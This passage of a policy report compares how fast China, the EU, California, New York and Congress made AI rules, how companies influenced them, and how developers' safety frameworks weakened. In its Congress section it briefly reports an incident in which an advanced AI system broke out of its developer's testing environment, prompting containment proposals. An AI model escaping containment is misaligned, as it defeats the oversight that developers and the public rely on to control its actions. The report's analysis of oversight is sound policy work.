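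Under the measures, companies that offer generative AI to the public must obtain their training data lawfully, label generated images and video, handle complaints and stop illegal content. Developers of influential services must also pass the security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator.

The month of comments changed the text considerably. The draft would have required companies to ensure that a model's output was true and accurate, which no developer of language models can do, and would have given them three months to retrain a model after it produced banned content. The final measures dropped the three-month limit and require only effective steps to improve accuracy.

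The regulator also exempted systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. This exemption protects research, but it covers a developer's internal use of a new model, where companies in other countries have the most freedom too.

### California and New York

SB 53 took only 12 months partly because California had already spent a year on the subject. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Wiener introduced SB 53 about three months later.

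Either count can be right, depending on the question. Californians who wanted a frontier AI law waited 23 months for it, and the time lost to a veto is part of how long lawmaking takes. But Wiener added the law's main transparency duties only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect. SB 1047's failure delayed California's law but also let Wiener draft a more up-to-date one.

The second bill was also easier to pass because it required less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. New York similarly relaxed its timeline. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have applied 90 days after the governor signed it, but Hochul negotiated changes before signing, and companies now have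 until January 1, 2027.

### The US federal government

Congress has been considering frontier AI for slightly longer than the EU took to adopt the whole AI Act, and it has not passed a law on it. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed requiring developers of advanced AI models to get a license, but the Senate never voted on the proposal. Republicans later tried to stop US states from regulating AI instead. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have kept states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

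President Trump then tried to do part of this on his own. In an order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge US state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. But a president can't cancel a state's law by order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

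The administration's priorities changed after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) says the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state laws. Eight weeks after the announcement, Trump signed the June 2 order on early government access to frontier models. No legislature in the table has worked that fast, though the order created no duties for developers.

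Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. Violations could have cost developers up to $1 million a day.

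The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its most disputed part would have preempted US state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that those states' attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. AI safety groups objected at once, and the head of one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn the existing minimum into a maximum.

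On July 23, seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Rep. Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require developers to report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that depend on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic risks it addresses, leaving child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft, now supports the bill because of this change, according to a release from Trahan.

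The bill's supporters also cited a recent incident. A statement in Rep. Lori Trahan's July release said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, apparently the same one. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he pressed for a committee session on the bill in September.

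By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). House leaders, who decide which bills get a vote, had not scheduled one for any of them.

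Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, but the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can introduce the same text again the next day, though committees have to start over.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of US state laws to survive the midterms, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe. Oversight will probably change first, because committee chairs can demand documents and testimony without passing a law. A federal standard needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Since he has wanted preemption all along, Democrats may have to accept some preemption of state laws.

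Congress moved much faster on a smaller problem. The House passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, 11 months after senators first introduced it. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The criminal ban applied at once, but platforms got a year to set up a way for victims to have images removed.

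### What makes a rule fast

China's government looks like the obvious explanation for its speed, and it is part of it. The Cyberspace Administration did not have to win a vote or worry that a court would strike the measures down. But the same government has spent years on a general AI law without passing one, and each of the three governments has made some rules quickly and others slowly:

| Government | Faster | Slower |
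|---|---|---|
| China | Generative AI measures, 4 months | General AI law, on the plan in 2023 and still not passed by 2025 |
| European Union | Ban on AI-generated sexual images, about 11 months after the scandal | High-risk duties, 79 to 87 months |
| US Congress | Take It Down Act, 11 months | Frontier AI, 39 months so far |

Each time, the narrower rule was faster. Broad laws take longer because more industries lobby over them and more committees claim jurisdiction. After they pass, more standards and authorities have to be ready before they can work. Colorado had this problem too. In 2024 its legislature passed a broad law on AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions, then postponed it in 2025 before any of its duties had applied.

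But narrow bills also stall. The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the AI Act and fairly similar to SB 53, which California passed in nine months. One difference is preemption: a federal frontier law also settles what the 50 US states may do, so a bill about a handful of companies becomes a dispute over the powers of every state legislature. Narrowing preemption won the bill new support but did not bring it to a vote.

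A visible incident speeds up rulemaking when the remedy is obvious and few people will defend the conduct. Almost nobody in the European Parliament wanted to defend software that makes fake nude images of strangers. When a model escapes its testing environment, lawmakers can reasonably disagree about whether to require better containment, outside audits, licenses or nothing new. In Congress, the July incident led to a proposed amendment and an appeal to House leaders. ChatGPT's launch was a shock everywhere, yet China responded about two years before the EU's duties began.

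Political will is harder to test, because people tend to infer it from how quickly a law passes. A more useful test is what happens if lawmakers do nothing. If the EU had not passed its amendment by August 2, 2026, companies would have come under high-risk duties without the standards they needed to comply, so even opponents of the delay had to take a position by that date. The Council says legislators gave this part of the package "utmost priority." If Congress does nothing about the FRONTIER Act, developers carry on as before, and House members have no deadline to meet.

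This also helps explain why lawmakers attached their chip measures to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than 60 years, so a provision that gets into the final text will very probably become law. A standalone AI bill has no such deadline. The comparison covers only about ten rules, too few to measure how much each cause contributes, but their speed tracks whether missing a deadline would have serious consequences more closely than it tracks the form of government.

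### Whether these rules kept pace

To keep pace, a government needs rules that are in place before serious harm occurs, that still fit the technology when they take effect, and that officials can check.

| Rule | Before serious harm? | Still fits when it applies? | Can officials check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | No | Mostly | Not well until the standards are ready |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Partly, since nobody could enforce them for the first year | Mostly, because the Commission can adjust who is covered | Yes, since August 2026 |
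| China's measures | Yes, for public chatbots | Yes for public services, but internal use is exempt | Yes, often before release |
| SB 53 | Yes, for the catastrophes it defines | Partly, because of its compute threshold | Partly, through reports and whistleblowers but no required audits |
| RAISE Act | Probably, if nothing happens before January | Partly, for the same reason as SB 53 | Partly, through a new state office that will receive reports |
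| US order of June 2 | Partly, since developers may decline | Unknown, because the framework is secret | Only with developers that take part |
| Congress on frontier AI | No rule yet | No rule yet | No rule yet |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are the clearest case of rules coming too late, because serious harm occurred before the first draft. Dutch tax officials had used a risk-scoring system while wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The European Commission proposed the duties three months later. Those for systems that help decide who gets public benefits will now start almost seven years after the resignation.

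The duties fit AI systems better than their age suggests because they depend on what a system is used for. Legislators had settled most of the wording by March 2024, nearly 45 months before the duties apply. Even if AI time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow more than 80-fold in that time. But checking hiring software for bias makes sense however capable the model behind it is. General-purpose agents will be harder to classify, because a company might use the same agent to screen job applicants and answer customers when its developer had neither task in mind.

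China's rules were the best timed. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public on August 31, 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect. Hundreds of millions of people therefore first used a Chinese chatbot when rules for it were already in force, whereas people in the EU, California and New York were using chatbots before their rules were. Chinese officials could also check a service before it launched instead of investigating it afterwards.

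However, none of the three tests measures whether a rule is good. China's measures were quick partly because the regulator already had a system for controlling what people publish online and extended it to chatbots. The measures arrived on time, but they harm a user who asks about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, because she will not get an honest answer and no independent court will hear her complaint.

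Fast action in the United States has harmed fair procedure more than free speech. Anthropic had no hearing before the June 12 order forced it to switch off two models. Companies already have to obey the Commerce Department's chip-rental rule, and only now will the department take comments on it. Such measures are also easy to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI after less than 15 months, when developers had barely begun to report under it.

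The EU also gave up some consultation to pass its amendment quickly. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, and an advisory committee of regional and local governments gave its opinion on May 7, too late to influence the deal that negotiators announced at about the same time. Job applicants and borrowers lost the most, because they will wait another 16 months for protection from biased software, and longer if the vendor leaves its product unchanged.

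A long procedure does not guarantee a workable law. The EU consulted widely and negotiated for 38 months but still set a deadline that its own standards bodies could not meet.

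## Who sets the agenda for AI legislation

Agenda-setting power is influence over which problems and options lawmakers consider. It is harder to observe than a vote because an option that nobody proposes leaves no record. Political scientists have looked for this power in different places, and their theories make different predictions about AI.

### Three theories and their predictions

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized colleagues who measured power by who won disputed decisions. They imagined a professor who plans to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but stays silent, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal. The policy's supporters win without a vote. If AI companies have this kind of power, the measures they fear most should disappear before any vote.

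A bill's failure is weak evidence of company influence, because most bills fail. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found 558 bills with AI titles in Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. Congress enacts only a few percent of bills on any subject. The evidence is stronger when companies object to one provision and lawmakers remove it but pass the rest of the bill.

Over four years, John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that problems and solutions develop separately. Specialists work on their favorite solutions for years and wait for a suitable problem. When a crisis or an election makes lawmakers willing to act, they have little time to develop new solutions, so they choose from existing ones. Kingdon also found that presidents and members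 of Congress mostly decide which subjects get attention, while less visible specialists supply the options. For AI, this predicts that companies will have more influence over what a law requires than over whether lawmakers take up AI.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) compares disputes over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid no attention, because politicians deferred to managers' expertise and left the details to informal groups. Once voters cared, managers' expertise and access counted for less. If the same pattern holds for AI, companies will probably win on technical standards and late amendments, and lose when the public is watching.

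### Interviews, comments and lobbying records

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank employees. They saw a list of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy such as private meetings (13), influence through academia (10) and control of information (9).

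One interviewee thought that announcements such as Anthropic's safety framework and AI companies' voluntary commitments at the White House in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might like to turn their existing practices into law, because they would avoid new compliance costs while competitors had to catch up. The interviews took place in early 2024, more than a year before California passed SB 53.

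The study is small, and the researchers invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Showing interviewees a list of channels may also have encouraged them to name some they would not have thought of. But most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, so they were not simply hostile to industry. They mainly worried that lobbying would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed economist George Stigler's older theory of regulatory capture, in which established companies want strict rules that keep competitors out.

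Lobbying records show that industry has the most access to policymakers. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which industry, including companies that don't develop AI, employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held that year were with industry. These figures measure effort rather than success, since a company may lobby hardest when it is losing.

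Written comments are easier to study because US agencies publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, excluding form letters and anything under two pages. It used language models to extract every source the comments cited. Comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. These results count against the idea that companies are overwhelming officials with technical material.

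This is surprising because companies often ask for AI policy to be based on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. But companies may leave part of the argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources over three times as often as individual companies did. Companies may also be persuasive without citing anyone because they know their own products.

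Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed anything. They cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Comments are the most public way to influence an agency, and Culpepper's theory suggests that the more effective lobbying happens in private, so the finding does little to rule out capture elsewhere.

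*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion than either of these studies. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, it describes lobbying, large donations, former officials taking jobs at AI companies, and retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers. These examples show that companies use such methods, but finding out how often the methods change a law requires comparing what companies asked for with what they got.

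### What companies asked for in Europe

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking the European Commission to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI, and legislators eventually delayed them by 12 to 16 months. The duties for general-purpose models, which the companies had also wanted to pause, began on time.

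Snow (2026) notes in *Nobody is governing AI* that the EU's retreat came after sustained lobbying by US technology companies and pressure from Washington. The companies also had a good argument, because the technical standards were late. One expert interviewed in 2024 suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the standards bodies. If so, they would have helped create the reason for the EU's retreat, but nobody has shown that this happened.

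Companies had closer access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers got their own workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak. The third draft no longer required every developer of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which moved to an optional list. It kept a requirement for outside evaluation, with exceptions. Culpepper would expect companies to do well on an issue like this, which few voters followed, and they got part of what they wanted.

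### How safety frameworks became law

Safety frameworks appeared first on a company's website and later in a statute. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The nonprofit evaluator now called METR had helped develop the concept, so it did not come from companies alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would do the same.

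State Senator Scott Wiener had already put a version of the companies' own safety policies into SB 1047, his first California bill on frontier models. It would have made developers write and follow a safety protocol, but it went much further than their policies did. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and it would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

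When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by the risk of their use. He also asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, favored transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way, though more of the change came after legislators had voted.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
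|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

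Lawmakers in both California and New York kept the requirements that leading developers already met and dropped the ban on risky releases. This only partly fits Bachrach and Baratz's theory, because California's legislature voted for the ban in 2024 and the governor's veto was very visible. New York is closer to Culpepper's quiet politics. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban months after the legislature had passed it, and lawmakers approved the agreed changes in 2026.

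SB 53's text is similar to the companies' documents. Anthropic's 2023 policy described levels of dangerous ability, tests for each level and the safeguards a model at that level would need. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they set and test such thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up, but the statute does not require such a promise. A developer could set lax thresholds and still comply, as long as it published its framework and followed it. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

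SB 53 adds protections that a company policy cannot create. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can also sue a developer for ignoring its own framework.

Companies helped get outside audits removed from SB 53, as lawmakers sought to reduce opposition to the bill. Within a year, in July 2026, Illinois made such audits law in a bill that Amodei says Anthropic supported.

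### Company drafts in Congress

Anthropic has gone from commenting on bills to writing them. Alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay, it published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and Amodei promised substantial financial backing for it. He based the approach on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. The proposal would require outside tests, let the government block models, and require developers to protect their model weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

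In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker than the June proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

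| | June proposal | Leaked October bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may test models | A public agency, or private testers that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators without a license |
| When the government may block a model | When it finds an unacceptable risk in light of outside testing | When it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The October bill would also have overridden some US state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the whole bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

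Some of the experts interviewed in 2024 would have expected this difference. Wei and colleagues observed that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A more generous explanation is that Anthropic wrote a bill it thought could pass. The requirement to go to court could also be a version of the protection against political favoritism that Amodei had asked for in June. Between that request and the bill, the government had shut off two Anthropic models. Still, a court case takes time, and a power that officials can use only when a catastrophe is imminent is much narrower than the power over aircraft that Amodei had compared it to.

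OpenAI instead backed an existing proposal. On September 15, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The bill had included audits for almost eight weeks by then, so the company was endorsing an idea lawmakers had already proposed.

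*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also the developer most supportive of separate talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that those talks would let the industry police itself. When two leading developers prefer different negotiations, lawmakers can choose between company proposals as well as between companies and their critics. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has obtained a federal law so far.

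### Election money in 2026

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a much lower figure of $29 million, which covers only direct spending up to late October by groups that promote AI.

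The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides US state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, which had more than $50 million in April and did not have to name its other donors (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, but Amodei gave $1 million himself (Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026)).

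The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a clear opponent of AI regulation. It may have hoped mainly to discourage other legislators.

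Both networks had high success rates in the primaries. By about July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and two were still awaiting theirs, according to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Such rates mean little if a group mostly backs candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) checked this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

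Leading the Future was more cautious in the fall. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, which he linked to public anger over data centers and jobs. The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where super PACs tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

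The safety side had mixed results too. In Colorado, the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican congressman whom Public First spent $600,000 to oppose. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help a Republican win his primary, but he then lost to the incumbent Democrat (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Democrats did well across the country, so neither network deserves much credit or blame for most of these results.

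Election money can also influence legislators through fear, an effect that counting winners doesn't measure. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would oppose candidates hostile to advanced technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who dropped an idea in response would be acting like Bachrach and Baratz's professor. But members of Congress kept introducing AI bills after Bores lost, and the November results probably weakened the threat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

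### Where the industry lost

The industry's best-known defeat came in July 2025, when the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing US state AI laws. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban into a budget bill of about a thousand pages, which passed the House in May by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterward that she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no if she had. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against it, so the industry was not united.

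By then, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted exceptions for child safety and for musicians' voices. She abandoned the deal within about a day, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The companies that wanted the ban had gotten it through the House with little debate, but they lost once governors, parents' groups and musicians noticed it.

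The same pattern appears in several other decisions:

| Decision | Public attention | Result for the companies that lobbied |
|---|---|---|
| House vote on the ban, May 2025 | Low | Won |
| Senate vote on the ban, July 2025 | High | Lost |
| Changes to the RAISE Act after its passage | Low | Won most of what they wanted |
| EU delay for high-risk AI | Low | Won part of what they wanted |
| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | High among AI specialists, lower among voters | Opponents of the bill won |
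| Ballot measures on data centers, November 2026 | High | Lost 40 of 41 |

These are only a few decisions, and the ratings of public attention are rough. The two votes on the ban are the best comparison because they concern the same proposal a few weeks apart, though in different chambers, and they fit Culpepper's theory well. SB 1047 fits less well, because newspapers and celebrities argued about it for months and its opponents still won. But the opponents had to persuade only one governor, and most voters had probably never heard of the bill.

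Governments can also keep an option off the agenda themselves. Snow reports that a White House letter effectively killed a Utah bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans, even though its sponsor was a Republican. The administration wanted a single national policy, which could explain the letter, and there is no evidence in the record that a company asked for it. In Georgia, by contrast, a bill to make large electricity users pay for the infrastructure they need failed after heavy lobbying by the data center industry.

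### Capture, expertise or lawmakers' own ends

A law that resembles a company's proposal may be a sign of capture, but Wei and colleagues call it capture only if the law harms the public interest and industry influence is the reason. SB 53 partly meets the second condition, since lawmakers dropped audits to reduce opposition. Whether it meets the first depends on how much safety the audits would have added and what they would have cost, which people still dispute. SB 53 doesn't fit Stigler's version of capture well, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep new competitors out.

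Lawmakers may also copy companies because companies know more. Dickinson accepts that policymakers need this expertise but points out that the companies supplying it have a stake in the outcome. Support from more independent people makes expertise a more plausible explanation, and there is some: METR helped develop safety frameworks, and Newsom's academics favored transparency. But the academics were not entirely independent. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz.

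In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff offer a third explanation. They argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by providing information and drafts that the legislators lack the staff to produce. The legislator gets further toward her own goal and the company gets a bill closer to its preferences, without either having to change the other's mind.

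This describes Wiener well. He had wanted to regulate frontier models before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and after the veto he needed a bill the governor would sign. Safety frameworks were useful because the companies had already promised to publish them, so they could hardly call the requirement unworkable. He combined them with legal penalties and with the whistleblower protection that had been in the bill from the start. But his bill also lost the ban and the audits he had supported a year earlier, which the subsidy theory does not explain. The more likely reason is pressure from companies and from a governor who listened to them.

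Kingdon's prediction therefore holds up best. Companies supplied much of the content of these laws, but they could not stop lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois from passing them or get Congress to override them. Companies' influence over content matters less when other legislatures can disagree. When California left out audits, Illinois could still require them. If Congress preempts state rules on frontier models, a company that gets a provision removed from the federal law will have removed it in every state.

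## Whether developers keep their own safety rules

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Both states let developers write their own frameworks, so the laws hold a company only to its own promises, and only if someone outside the company can tell when it breaks one.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts from a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Staff test new models for that ability. If a model has it, or they can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards it has promised for that threshold. These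 safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers, and protection of the model weights against theft. Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

This procedure can change what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on these safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

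Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for automated AI research, though their versions differ a good deal. The companies set these thresholds because AI that speeds up its own development would make every other danger arrive sooner.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of AI, or models that could replace all its researchers | At the "Critical" level, a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |
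| What should follow | Security projects, monitoring of internal AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal governance bodies |
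| Effect of competitors | Most promises to delay depend on what competitors do | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

Anthropic defines doubling the pace of progress as making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in training compute, doubling the pace equals an 81-fold increase in one year. A company progressing that fast would meet Anthropic's threshold but still be far from OpenAI's.

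In all three companies, the people who can approve a model work for the company or sit on its board. Anthropic has one unusual check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust and the board must approve a risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors would pose anyway. Otherwise, the two executives decide and then inform the trust and the board. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

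### Promises that became conditional

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

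Anthropic gave up that commitment on February 24, 2026. It reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet. Since then it has separated the plans it will carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

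Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

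Other promises had already become weaker or conditional:

| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval left too little time for better tests |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Made its own adoption of the framework potentially dependent on other companies | Some safeguards do little for society unless everybody uses them |
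| March 2025 | Anthropic | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next risk level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to lower requirements after a competitor's risky release | The release would already have changed the overall risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders at its third security level | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by ordinary users was the larger danger |

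The last change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. The stated reason is plausible, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before having to meet it.

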